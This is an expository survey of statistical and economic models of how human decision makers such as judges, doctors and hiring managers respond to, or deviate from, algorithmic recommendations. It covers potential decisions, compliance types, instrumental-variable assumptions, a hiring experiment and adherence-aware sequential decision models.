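# Modelling a decision maker's freedom to deviate from an algorithm's recommendation

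## What does it mean for a person to have the final say over a recommendation?

In many hospitals, courts and firms, an algorithm recommends a course of action and a person decides whether to take it. A program may suggest that a doctor order a test, give a judge a rating of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, or recommend a job applicant to a manager. Researchers in statistics, economics and computer science have built formal models of this arrangement, mostly to design better advice. These models have to represent the person's freedom to refuse in some way, because an algorithm that only advises can affect outcomes only through the person's decision.

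The *decision maker* is the person who receives the recommendation and makes the final decision. The *designer*, such as a hospital or a firm, chooses the algorithm and the goal it serves. A *deviation*, or override, is a decision that differs from the recommendation.

### From data to outcome

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, draw the arrangement as a chain in which data go into an algorithm, the algorithm produces a recommendation, and a human turns the recommendation into a decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, add an outcome to this chain. In their model, a *recommendation rule* takes the recorded data about a case, written X, and returns "yes", "no" or no recommendation. The decision maker then makes a yes-or-no decision D, and an outcome Y follows. The designer wants a good Y but controls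 only the rule.

For the doctor, X might be the patient's record, D the choice of whether to test, and Y the patient's health. For the judge, the recommendation comes from a risk assessment and Y is public safety. For the hiring manager, X is the application file and Y is what the new worker adds to the firm.

In each case the decision maker may have *private information*, written U, which is anything relevant they know that X does not contain. It need not be secret. For example, the manager may have talked to the applicant and learned of their interest in a field the company wants to enter. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, mention a patient's attitude and a defendant's expressions of remorse, which are hard to measure and so are rarely recorded in a database. They add that people often only suspect that such signals are useful, and that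 until recently organisations had few methods for finding out. Including private information in a model therefore allows for the possibility that a judge has some, without establishing that any particular judge does.

The word "subject" is used in two ways in this literature. McLaughlin and Spiess use "subjects" for the people who make hiring decisions in their experiment, while Xu and Dean's "decision subject" is the person about whom the judge decides. The latter is better called the *person affected*. Sometimes the decision maker is also the person affected, as when a patient chooses their own treatment. Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) study this situation in *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments*, where a planner recommends a treatment to a series of people, each of whom takes it or declines. These people are free to deviate because they make the decision, and they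 would be equally free if they were deciding for somebody else.

### What would have happened otherwise

Judging whether a decision is good requires comparing it with the alternative. Statisticians do this with *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is what would happen in a case if the decision were yes, Y(0) is what would happen if it were no, and the difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect of deciding yes. Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, so if a doctor sends a patient home, nobody learns how that patient would have fared after a test.

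An algorithm working alone can at best estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among cases with the same data X, and choose "yes" wherever that average is not negative. McLaughlin and Spiess call this rule the *automation benchmark*. Its value is the result the designer would get by carrying out the algorithm's best decision directly. Someone who knew both X and U could do better, because they could average over narrower groups of cases.

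Decision makers often receive advice in the form of a probability, and the usual minimum requirement for a probability is *calibration*. Of all the cases to which a calibrated model gives 70%, 70% turn out positive. For a yes-or-no event, Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, writes this condition as p(s = 1 | p̂) = p̂, where s = 1 means that the event occurs and p̂ is the predicted probability.

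Calibration is useful because it lets one party forecast and another decide. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives the example of a traveller who knows that every city's forecast is calibrated, so she can use the same rule everywhere, such as taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%. If the forecasts were uncalibrated, she would first have to do some statistics to find out what "70%" means in each city. The forecaster and the decision maker don't have to weigh errors the same way, because each decision maker can set a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is for them.

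But calibration is a weaker guarantee than it seems. A forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain, in a place where it rains on half of all days, is calibrated. *On Individual Risk* (2014) points out that this holds even if it rains exactly every second day, a pattern that would be easy to predict. More generally, Simeone notes that a predictor that ignores the case entirely and always reports the overall frequency is calibrated.

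Hullman and colleagues argue that acting directly on a calibrated probability is safe only if the decision maker has no private information, meaning nothing relevant beyond what went into the model. The hiring example in McLaughlin and Spiess, with numbers invented here, shows why. A good worker is worth 1 to the firm, a bad one 0, and hiring costs 0.6, so the firm should hire anyone whose chance of being good is at least 60%. Suppose a calibrated algorithm gives every applicant in a group a 70% chance. Under the automation benchmark, the firm hires them all and gains an average of 0.10 per applicant. An interview then divides the group into equal halves, with 90% good workers in one and 50% in the other. The algorithm is still perfectly calibrated, but a manager who hires only the better half gains 0.15 per applicant in the group, more than the benchmark. A manager who misreads the interview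 and hires only the worse half deviates from the algorithm just as often but loses 0.05 per applicant in the group.

### Why good recommendations need not produce good decisions

When a person has the final say, a good recommendation does not always lead to an equally good decision. Xu and Dean cite a study in which clinicians chose antidepressants with or without recommendations from a machine-learning system. The recommendations did not make the clinicians more accurate, and both groups did significantly worse than the system alone. They also cite two studies of risk assessment in pretrial and sentencing decisions, where the tools had little overall effect on what judges did. McLaughlin and Spiess report a review of 53 articles that compared the person alone, the algorithm alone and the person with the algorithm's help. The assisted person did best in only 16. In the others, people may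 still have made better decisions with the algorithm's help than without it, even where the algorithm alone did better.

The decision maker may misperceive the algorithm's advice. In one of Xu and Dean's illustrations, a loan manager underweighs high probabilities and so treats an honest estimate of 0.8 that the applicant will repay as if it were 0.67. The algorithm would have to report 0.94 to get a decision that fits 0.8. The decision maker may also have other goals, like the manager who prefers applicants he gets along with.

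A recommendation may also change the consequences of a decision for the person making it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) considers a decision maker who treats the recommendation as a default and sees a penalty in departing from it. A judge may hesitate to overrule a high-risk rating, and a doctor may fear the consequences of departing from recommended procedure. This decision maker follows the advice too readily, even when their own information should have prevailed.

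There is a more basic difficulty, though, and it arises even for a decision maker with clear perception, the right aims and nothing to fear. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, state it with a few lines of arithmetic. (The paper belongs to the age of expert systems. Its latest dated references are from 1988, and 2013 is the year it went online.) Imagine an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who, alone, is right 60% of the time. Knowing that the aid makes mistakes, the user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but cannot tell the good half from the bad. Rejecting advice also uses up time, so that after a rejection the user is right only 40% of the time. The combined accuracy is

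0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55,

which is worse than the aid alone and worse than the user alone. This user would do better to accept everything or to ignore the aid altogether.

The 40% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If rejecting advice took no time, the same user would reach 65%, which is better than working alone. That would still fall short of the aid because, without discernment, the combined figure is an average of two accuracies, which can't exceed the larger of them.

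If the user accepts 70% of the correct advice and only 30% of the wrong advice, with the same time penalty, accuracy rises to 66%. Lehner and colleagues count this as a moderate improvement, but always accepting the advice would still give 70%. By their equation, the user would have to accept about 78% of the correct advice and reject about 78% of the wrong advice to do better than that. Users can instead judge when their own answers are likely to be wrong. A user who can predict this correctly 70% of the time, without delay, and who follows the aid when they expect to be wrong, reaches 74%.

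Lehner and colleagues argue against assuming that people are more likely to accept good advice than bad, because this would require the weaker problem solver to be able to correct the stronger one before doing any independent work. Their argument is convincing when the person and the aid use the same data. It is much less convincing for a doctor who has examined the patient, because private information could enable a less accurate judge to spot a more accurate one's mistakes. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) models a decision maker who follows recommendations only part of the time over a sequence of decisions. In some of its examples, the person and algorithm together do strictly worse than either alone, and in others they do strictly better.

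### Three things called freedom

So far, "freedom" has meant only that the person may reject the recommendation. The word covers at least three things, and a decision maker can have one without the others.

In the simplest sense, a person has the final say if she has **open options**, meaning that every decision remains available to her whatever the algorithm recommends. A judge, for example, may release a defendant with a high risk score and detain one with a low score. A model can represent this by giving the decision maker the same set of actions under every recommendation. Having open options resembles what philosophers call the freedom to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) traces to Hobbes, Locke and Hume the view that a person has this freedom if she would have acted differently had she preferred to. Open options are easy to grant. The reluctant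 judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's 2022 paper has them, and so does a clinician whose right to override rests on a legal duty of human oversight, however burdensome that right is to use.

A more demanding sense, **own grounds**, requires that the decision can rest on the decision maker's own information and aims. This resembles self-determination, the other aspect of free will that most early modern writers recognised. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) similarly describe autonomy as competence and values that are authentically one's own, and they apply it to the decision maker, where most earlier work looked at the people affected. They see the lack of warning signs as a threat to competence. A radiologist can tell when a patient didn't hold their breath during a scan and knows that the image will be worse. Most AI systems give their users no comparable signal,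 so a doctor may be entitled to reject any output but have no basis for choosing which ones to reject.

The rate at which people override an algorithm is a poor measure of whether they decide on their own grounds. The undiscerning user in Lehner's example overrides the aid half the time, but nothing he knows affects when he does so. A manager who checks each recommendation against her own interview notes and agrees with all of them has far more freedom to decide on her own grounds, even though she never overrides one.

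The remaining sense is **unpredictability**, meaning that nobody can foresee the decision. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) uses "freedom" in roughly this way and keeps it separate from free will. It counts a system as free only if outside observers lack even reliable probabilities for what it will do. A radioactive atom is not free in this sense, because physicists can state the odds of its decay. *A Turing test for free will* (2013) considers a different observer, the decider herself, who in general cannot work out her decision in advance, whether or not the process behind it is deterministic.

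Unpredictability is separate from having options and having reasons. A good doctor who always orders a heart test for crushing chest pain is easy to predict, but she could choose otherwise and has good reasons for her choice. An official who had to settle every case by tossing a coin would have no say in the decisions, even though they would be hard to predict.

Formal models capture these senses to different degrees. The 2024 model of McLaughlin and Spiess includes open options, because either decision can follow any recommendation (they define a "potential decision" for each recommendation). It also lets the decision maker act on their own grounds, through the private information U and through preferences that may differ from the designer's. It does not include unpredictability in the strict sense, because the rule, the recommendation and U together determine the decision. The designer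 is uncertain about the decision only because U is hidden.

The judge in Xu and Dean's model has less of a final say. He can choose any option and may have his own aims, but he has no private information, and in the first part of the analysis he responds to advice in a fixed way that the algorithm can learn. The algorithm then picks the recommendation that will bring his decision closest to its own. Xu and Dean call this a "soft" way of implementing the algorithm's decision that approximates replacing the judge.

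## Can a free choice be written down as a response to a recommendation?

McLaughlin and Spiess represent a person who is free to refuse advice with a list of what she would decide under each piece of advice she might receive. In the version of their paper dated November 2026, the decision maker sees the message that the rule f sends ("do", "do not" or no recommendation) but not the data X behind it, although she may already know much of what X contains. Her *potential decision* D(r) is the decision she would take on receiving message r, given her private information U, whether or not f sends r.

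The notation copies that of the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0), with messages in place of decisions and decisions in place of outcomes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) had already used a simpler version for an experiment in which a judge saw a risk score for some defendants and not for others. In that version, each case has two potential decisions, one with the score and one without it.

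### Eight patterns of response

With three possible messages and two possible decisions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. McLaughlin and Spiess sort them into four types. For a hiring manager they look like this:

| Type | Told "do not hire" | Told nothing | Told "hire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | reject | reject | reject |
| Ignore | hire | hire | hire |
| Comply | reject | reject | hire |
| Comply | reject | hire | hire |
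| Defy | hire | reject | reject |
| Defy | hire | hire | reject |
| Change | hire | reject | hire |
| Change | reject | hire | reject |

A manager who defies the algorithm does the opposite of what it recommends. In the "change" patterns, a manager makes one decision without advice and the other with advice, whatever the advice is.

The types describe cases, so the same manager can have different types for different applicants. She may ignore advice about an applicant she has worked with but follow it for one she knows nothing about. Her type in a given case is hidden because she receives only one message and makes only one decision. If the algorithm recommends hiring and she hires, four of the eight patterns fit, and in two of them she would have hired without any advice. Her agreement is therefore no evidence that the recommendation influenced her.

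### The recommendation as an instrument

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients are free to decline a treatment. Suppose a trial offers a drug to people chosen at random, and some of them refuse it. Comparing those who took the drug with those who refused would be misleading, since the refusers may already have been healthier. But the offer is random, and if it affects health only by changing who takes the drug, researchers can use it to estimate the drug's effect. They call such an offer an *instrumental variable*, or instrument.

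In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the recommendation corresponds to the offer in the trial, and the decision corresponds to the treatment. U is a hidden factor that affects both the decision and the outcome, as the patients' health does in the trial. The comparison depends on *exclusion*, the assumption that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision.

Exclusion fails when the recommendation changes how someone carries out a decision. In the pretrial experiment, a risk score might lead the judge to release a defendant under stricter conditions, which could affect whether he commits a new crime. A model that records only "release" or "detain" would miss this. Similarly, a manager who hires someone against the algorithm's advice might supervise the new worker more closely. If the advice just makes her read the file more carefully before she decides, exclusion still holds,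 because the extra care affects the outcome only through her decision.

The comparison with a drug trial also fails because an algorithm does not choose its recommendations at random. Every applicant with the same data gets the same recommendation, so nobody can compare similar applicants who got different ones. *Mind the Gap* (2023) likewise notes that a randomised recommendation can serve as an instrument, but one that is only the output of a predictive model cannot.

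### Reducing a person to two answers

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume *monotonicity*, which means that a recommendation can move the decision maker only towards what it recommends. Writing 1 for "hire" and 0 for "reject", the condition is

D("do not") ≤ D(none) ≤ D("do").

This rules out all the "defy" and "change" patterns. Two facts are then enough to describe the decision maker in each case. Her *active decision*, A, is what she does when the algorithm is in use but gives no recommendation. Her *compliance type*, C, is 1 if she would take whichever action the algorithm recommended and 0 if she would ignore the recommendation. She follows the recommendation if there is one and C = 1, and otherwise she does A.

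The assumption is partly about people and partly about rules. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that it would make sense to defy an algorithm that recommended bad candidates, or to follow a "change" pattern if the algorithm commented only on bad candidates, since any message would then be bad news. They argue that designers can avoid such rules. A designer has less control over a manager who resents being told what to do and therefore hires people the software rejects. The reduced model cannot represent her, even though she has open options and uses them. A penalty for departing from advice, as in the 2022 model of McLaughlin and Spiess, is easier to include because it turns some "ignore" cases into "comply" cases.

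### What a rule is worth

The value of a rule is the average outcome of the decisions people take under it. McLaughlin and Spiess split this value into two parts. The *triage effect* is the result if people carried out every recommendation exactly and decided the remaining cases as they did before the algorithm arrived. The *response effect* is the difference that their actual behaviour makes. If R is the recommendation and D₀ is the decision the person would take with no algorithm in use, the response effect averages

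- Y(D) − Y(R) over cases with a recommendation, and
- Y(D) − Y(D₀) over cases without one.

The second line can be nonzero because A and D₀ can differ. For example, a manager who knows that the algorithm gives no recommendation on difficult cases may take more care over them than she used to.

To illustrate the split with invented numbers, suppose 100 applicants look identical to the algorithm, but 60 are good and 40 are bad. Hiring a good applicant gains 0.5 and hiring a bad one loses 0.5.

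| | Good hired | Bad hired | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Manager alone | 45 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Manager told "hire" each time | 55 | 15 | 20 |

Hiring is worthwhile on average, so an algorithm working alone would hire everyone, for a total of 10. This is the automation benchmark. The manager does better on her own because she has met the applicants. When the algorithm recommends hiring all of them, she changes her mind about 15, 10 good and 5 bad, and the total rises to 20. This is complementarity, because the total is higher than either the manager or the algorithm achieves alone.

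The triage effect is 10, which is also what the firm would get if she followed the advice blindly. The response effect is another 10 and comes entirely from the 30 applicants she still turns down. Rejecting the five good ones costs the firm 2.5, but rejecting the 25 bad ones saves it 12.5.

The total can also be calculated by starting with the manager's active decisions. If these are the same as her decisions before the algorithm arrived, they are worth 17.5, and the 15 applicants she is persuaded to hire add 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the general formula, in which the value of a rule is the value of the active decisions, plus the effect of hiring applicants who are hired only because of a "hire" recommendation, minus the effect of hiring those who are rejected only because of a "do not hire" recommendation. So whether to recommend hiring depends on the applicants for whom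 the advice changes the manager's decision, and the average over all 100 can be a poor guide. If the same advice had persuaded her to hire 5 good applicants and 10 bad ones, the total would have fallen to 15, even though hiring would still be worthwhile on average.

### The hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested these ideas in an online experiment with 1,083 people. Each subject made hiring decisions about 25 fictional applicants, whose quality depended on the role they had applied for and on their personality type, labelled A to E. Subjects saw only the role, and the algorithm used only the personality type. All subjects could consult a chart showing how role and personality type related to quality. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either piece of information alone would decide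 correctly 76% of the time.

The researchers randomly assigned about 240 subjects to each of four algorithms and about 120 to no algorithm. Subjects received $2.04 for taking part and another $2.00 if one of their decisions, picked at random, was correct.

| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions | Deviations from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% | – |
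| Predictive | reject | hire | hire | hire | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | reject | hire | hire | reject | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage | reject | – | hire | hire | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary Triage | reject | – | hire | reject | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The Predictive algorithm is the automation benchmark. The Complementary algorithm is built on the assumption that people will hire engineers whatever it recommends, so it excludes them and gives the best advice for everyone else. This changes its recommendation for type E, because most type E applicants are good only when engineers are counted. The two Triage algorithms also withhold advice about types B and C, where the subject's knowledge of the role should be enough.

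The shares of good applicants in each type imply that following the Complementary algorithm exactly would be right for 18 of the 25 applicants, or 72%, and following the Predictive algorithm would be right for 19. Subjects with the Complementary algorithm nevertheless did best, because they overrode it when it recommended rejecting engineers. Their response effect was almost 10 percentage points, compared with close to zero for subjects with the Predictive algorithm. All three algorithms designed around the subject's knowledge led to better results than people or the algorithm could achieve alone. The difference between Complementary and Complementary Triage was too small to be statistically reliable.

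The conditions were unusually favourable. Subjects knew for certain that engineers were good, whereas a real manager's impressions are rarely that reliable. The designers also knew exactly what private information the subjects had. Even so, subjects used that information imperfectly. A perfectly rational person with the Complementary Triage algorithm would have made one mistake in 25 decisions, while real subjects made about five. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly, and as a group they did not achieve complementarity.

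### Learning from the person's mistakes

Designers usually start without knowing the private information or how people will respond to advice. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a designer who has data only on the quality of every applicant and on the decisions people made without an algorithm. They look for a *maximin* rule, the one with the best result in the worst case that the data and their assumptions allow.

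Besides monotonicity, they assume that active decisions are no worse on average than decisions made without an algorithm. They also need to assume that the manager is at least κ (kappa) times as likely to comply where she would have made a mistake as where she would have been right. If κ = 1, for example, she is at least as likely to comply in the first situation as in the second.

The resulting rule makes a recommendation only when the manager's mistakes are common enough to be worth correcting. When both kinds of error are equally bad, it recommends hiring if at least a share 1/(1 + κ) of the people the manager would have rejected are good, and rejection if at least the same share of the people she would have hired are bad. If both conditions hold, it chooses the recommendation with the larger guaranteed gain. If neither holds, it makes no recommendation.

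In the example of the 100 applicants, the manager alone rejects 45 people, of whom 15, or a third, are good. With κ = 1 the threshold is one half, so the rule makes no recommendation and the firm remains at 17.5. This is safe, but the firm forgoes the 2.5 that a "hire" recommendation would have added. The manager complies on 10 of the 15 good applicants she would have rejected and on 5 of the 30 bad ones, so she is four times as likely to comply when her rejection would have been wrong as when it would have been right. A designer who knew this would set κ = 4, which lowers the threshold to one fifth, and would recommend hiring.

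McLaughlin and Spiess applied the rule to the decisions of the subjects who had no algorithm. When κ is close to zero, the rule recommends hiring type D, all of whom are good, and makes no recommendation about the others. As κ rises, it becomes the Predictive algorithm and eventually the Complementary one. But the data on unassisted decisions cannot show which value of κ is right, so the designer could not have learned from them in advance that the Complementary algorithm would do better. Most firms would have even less information, because they never find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

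### Why evidence about one rule may not carry over to another

A designer has to give people advice to learn how they respond to it. McLaughlin and Spiess propose randomly assigning each case to one of several recommendation rules. Comparing average outcomes across the rules then shows how well each performs in practice, without assuming anything about who complies. Statisticians call this an *intent-to-treat* comparison because it groups cases by the recommendation sent rather than the decision taken.

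If exclusion and monotonicity hold, the firm can learn more by randomising the advice. Suppose it gives "hire" advice for one group of 100 applicants like those in the example and no advice for another. With the advice, the manager makes 15 more hires and gains 2.5 more, so the average gain per extra hire is 2.5/15, or about 0.17. The firm doesn't learn which 15 hires were the extra ones.

A designer would also like to combine several rules by picking, for each type of applicant, the message that worked best. This requires *invariance*, the assumption that people respond to a given message in the same way whichever rule produces it. Invariance may fail in the example. The manager's 15 changes of mind make sense if she knows that the algorithm recommends hiring only for promising groups. If it began to recommend hiring every applicant, she would learn nothing from its advice and might go back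 to her own 55 choices. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore write the potential decision as D_f(r), with the rule f as a subscript. They add that the response may also depend on the interface, how the designer explains the rule and the person's experience with it.

McLaughlin and Spiess's own experiment gives some evidence against invariance. When they chose the best-performing recommendation for each personality type, the combined rule was identical to the Triage algorithm. If invariance held, this rule should do at least as well as every algorithm in the experiment, including the Complementary one at 81.6%. But the subjects who had the Triage algorithm scored 78.8%, and the gap is about two and a half times its standard error. Some of it could be luck, since the Complementary score was the highest of several, but it suggests that people responded differently to the same message depending on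 the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess say only that the combined rule's validity depends on invariance.

A person's response to advice may also depend on how often she sees it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, study this possibility using the pretrial experiment, in which a single judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. They suppose that a judge follows scores more readily the more often she sees them. As an invented example, suppose that always following the score would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points, and that the judge follows it 50% of the time when she sees it in half of her cases but 70% of the time when she sees it in all of them. The experiment would show an increase of 10 points, but giving her the score in every case would produce an increase of 14. If the judge instead pays less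 attention to "high risk" warnings as she sees more of them, an experiment that shows her few will overstate the effect.

Raji and Liu simulated such judges with data from the real experiment and found that the estimated effect on decisions could change up to tenfold for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. They assumed the shifts in behaviour, so the simulations show how much such shifts would matter, not whether real judges behave this way. The original researchers had tested whether one case influenced another and found no sign of it. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected this kind of influence, because it reordered the cases without changing the share that had a score.

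Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, assume nearly the opposite, that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability an AI system shows her, whatever policy the designer uses to decide what to disclose. In their experiment, people judged whether statements were true, with the help of a calibrated probability from the AI. They measured accuracy at each probability with 1,501 people and used the results to predict how well new participants would do under five different policies, some of which automated the clear cases and one of which reported only three levels of probability. Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

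This is good evidence that responses can carry over from one design to another, but Agarwal and colleagues explain when they would not. If the person and the AI system have much the same information, a reported 50% can mean different things under different policies. The evidence may be balanced, or the 50% may be an average over cases that the system considers certain one way or the other. In the second situation, the person could recognise the answer herself, so she would be much more accurate for the same reported number. In their experiment, however, people's judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's.

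The two experiments may also differ because they gave different kinds of advice. A calibrated 70% means the same under every policy, as it did for the traveller comparing weather forecasts, while the meaning of "hire" depends on how readily the algorithm recommends hiring. A designer who wants to reuse evidence about people's responses therefore has a reason to give them probabilities, although neither experiment compared the two kinds of advice directly.

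### Does a settled response deny freedom?

In this model, the message, the rule and U together determine the decision, and McLaughlin and Spiess include any randomness in people's behaviour in U. This may seem to leave no room for a free choice, since the decision maker's response to every possible message is fixed before she receives one.

But a potential decision describes what a person *would* do, not what she *must* do. A judge who knows that a defendant has just got a place in a treatment programme might decide to release him whatever his risk score. Her potential decisions are then all the same, but nothing forces her to make them. They are the same because she has a reason that outweighs any score, and without it they might differ. That is enough for the freedom to do otherwise as Hobbes, Locke and Hume understood it.

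The claim that U settles the decision also rules out almost no behaviour, since U can contain knowledge, loyalties, moods and even the toss of a coin. It is therefore hardly a denial of freedom. For the same reason, the model does not show whether someone is acting on her own grounds. A manager who relies on careful interview notes and one who relies on a whim can have identical potential decisions in every case. The response effect separates them only if the notes lead to outcomes that the designer counts as better. If a manager turns down a strong applicant because the job would be bad for him, her decision lowers the response effect just as a careless mistake would.

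A more serious objection is that there may be no fact about what an undecided person would have done under a message she never received. Raji and Liu describe the response differently, as a random event with a certain probability. Imagine 100 cases in which a manager is undecided. She hires 30 of the applicants if she gets no advice, and would hire 60 if the algorithm recommended it. These totals fit more than one account of the individual cases:

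| | Monotone account | Account with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Hired with or without the advice | 30 | 18 |
| Hired only with the advice | 30 | 42 |
| Hired only without the advice | 0 | 12 |
| Rejected with or without the advice | 40 | 28 |

No experiment on these hiring totals can show which of the two accounts is right, because the manager decides each case only once. The value of a rule depends only on the decisions people take under the messages they actually get, so someone who thinks their decisions under other messages are undefined can still compare rules by randomisation. But she would have to give up sorting cases into "comply" and "ignore", and any results that depend on this sorting, such as the average gain from each extra hire.

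The assumptions that do restrict the decision maker are monotonicity and invariance, because they concern how she will respond to advice she has not yet received. She can break either at any time. For example, a manager might learn that the firm designed its algorithm expecting her to overrule its advice about engineers, and decide to follow that advice instead. Her new potential decisions would fit the model as well as the old ones did, but the designer's predictions about her would be wrong.

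## What follows if freedom is modelled as a chance of not following advice?

A designer may know how often a person follows advice without knowing in which cases she will follow it. Some models use only this rate and treat each deviation as random. They leave out the compliance types of McLaughlin and Spiess, but they can handle long sequences of decisions, such as a course of treatment, in which one choice affects later options.

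These models start from a *Markov decision process*, which describes a sequence of decisions where the current state and the chosen action determine the expected reward and the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* gives an action for every state. Its value is the total reward expected from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet add an adviser. At each step, the decision maker follows the recommended policy with probability θ (theta), called the *adherence level*, and otherwise does what she usually does. Her effective policy is a mixture of the two:

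π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base.

Here π_alg is the recommended policy and π_base is her usual one. The designer knows θ and the usual policy and looks for the recommendations that give the mixture the highest value.

### When the best decision is the wrong advice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor's usual first step scores 5 and ends the treatment. A better path scores 10, but only if she also follows a second recommendation. If she starts on the better path and then returns to her usual practice, the score is 0.

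If the algorithm recommends the better path, she completes it with probability θ² and never starts it with probability 1 − θ. The advice is therefore worth 10θ² + 5(1 − θ).

| Adherence level θ | Value of advising the better path | Value of no advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 5 |

Taking the better path is the best decision at every θ, since a doctor who took both steps would earn twice as much. But recommending it to a doctor who follows less than half of the advice she gets is worse than saying nothing, because she too often starts the path without finishing it.

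Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a harsher example. A doctor might try a new treatment, but her habits at the next step would lead to a permanently bad state. If each period counts half as much as the one before, recommending the treatment is worse than no advice unless she follows more than 95% of recommendations. They also prove that, for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice designed for someone who always follows it does worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large margin. In the two-step example, if abandoning the better path lost 100, recommending it would be worth −0.4 even at θ = 0.9.

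These results depend on the doctor deciding afresh at each step. If she tossed one coin at the start and stuck to the result, recommending the better path would be worth 10θ + 5(1 − θ), or 7 at θ = 0.4, and would always be the right choice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that recommending the best path is right in general when there is a single toss. So a doctor who adopts or rejects a whole protocol needs different advice from one who reconsiders at every visit, even if both follow the same share of recommendations.

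### Which kinds of behaviour fit the model

People rarely toss coins, so Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask which other kinds of behaviour would call for the same advice, and they find five. In the first, the person's willingness to follow varies randomly, in any way that averages θ and is independent from one step to the next. The other four treat her as an opponent who chooses how closely to follow, anywhere between θ and 1, to make the result as bad as possible. Her choice may vary with both the state and the time, with the state alone, with the time alone, or not at all. In all four of these, she does the most harm to the best advice by following it as little as she is allowed to, so the designer can plan as if she followed it with probability θ.

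The match holds only for the best advice. If θ = 0.4 and the algorithm wrongly recommends the better path, a hostile doctor would always take the first step and then follow the second recommendation only 40% of the time. The hostile doctor then earns 4, while the coin-tossing doctor earns 4.6.

A sixth account, in which a person is willing to change her practice in only a limited number of states, does not fit with the other five. Under this account, even approximating the worst case well is computationally hard.

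### What the designer can compute

When θ and the usual policy are known, finding the best advice is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The value V of a state s satisfies

V(s) = θ · max Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) · Q(s, usual action),

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a now plus the discounted value of the state that follows, and the maximum is over all actions. In the two-step example, without discounting, the designer works backwards. Once the doctor is on the better path, her position is worth 10θ, so the algorithm should recommend that path only if 10θ is more than 5.

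Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the best advice depends only on the current state, needs no randomisation and changes only at certain thresholds of θ, such as 0.5 in the example. When θ is close to 1, the best advice is the same as for someone who always follows it. The value of the best advice never falls as θ rises, because a designer advising a more compliant person can imitate a lower θ by sometimes recommending her usual action. Within the model, advice adjusted to θ therefore never does worse than no advice.

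If the designer knows only a range for θ, planning for the lowest value gives the best guarantee. For example, if θ is between 0.4 and 0.7, the algorithm would recommend the usual first step, which guarantees 5, even though the better path would be worth 6.4 if θ were 0.7.

When decisions do not affect one another, as with a series of unrelated patients, the best advice does not depend on θ. The algorithm should recommend the best decision for each patient, even though some doctors will not follow its advice.

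Grand-Clément and Pauphilet used two simulations to estimate how much return is lost by ignoring θ. In the first, an operator decides when to repair a machine. If the operator's habit is never to repair it, advice designed for a perfect follower earns up to 13.3% less than adjusted advice, but there is no loss once θ reaches 0.88. If the operator's habits already keep the machine from getting stuck in the worst states, the loss is at most about 4%.

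In the second simulation, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug. Lower doses are less invasive, but sicker patients need higher ones to survive. Ignoring θ worsens results by up to 6.5% if the doctor always gives a low dose when deviating, by less than 1% if it is a medium dose and by almost nothing if it is a high dose. The effect of deviations therefore depends heavily on what people do when they deviate, as well as on how often they deviate.

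### Learning the adherence level while giving advice

Designers seldom know θ in advance. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, estimate it as the share of recommendations followed so far. After n recommendations with an estimate of θₙ, the next estimate is

θₙ₊₁ = (n θₙ + y)/(n + 1),

where y is 1 if the person followed the latest recommendation and 0 if she did not.

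They combine this estimate with *Q-learning*, a method that learns the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the person will take the best action at the next step. The adherence-aware version assumes that the person will do so with probability θ and otherwise act as usual. In the two-step example, ordinary Q-learning would value the first move on the better path at 10 and always recommend it. The adherence-aware version would value it at 8 if θ were 0.8, but at 4 if θ were 0.4, which is less than the value of the usual step.

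Faros and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the best achievable values under standard conditions on the rewards and on how fast the algorithm learns. They assume that θ stays constant and that the person shares the algorithm's goal. They also assume that her usual policy is known and always gives the same action in the same state, since otherwise the algorithm could not detect whether she had followed its advice or her usual policy.

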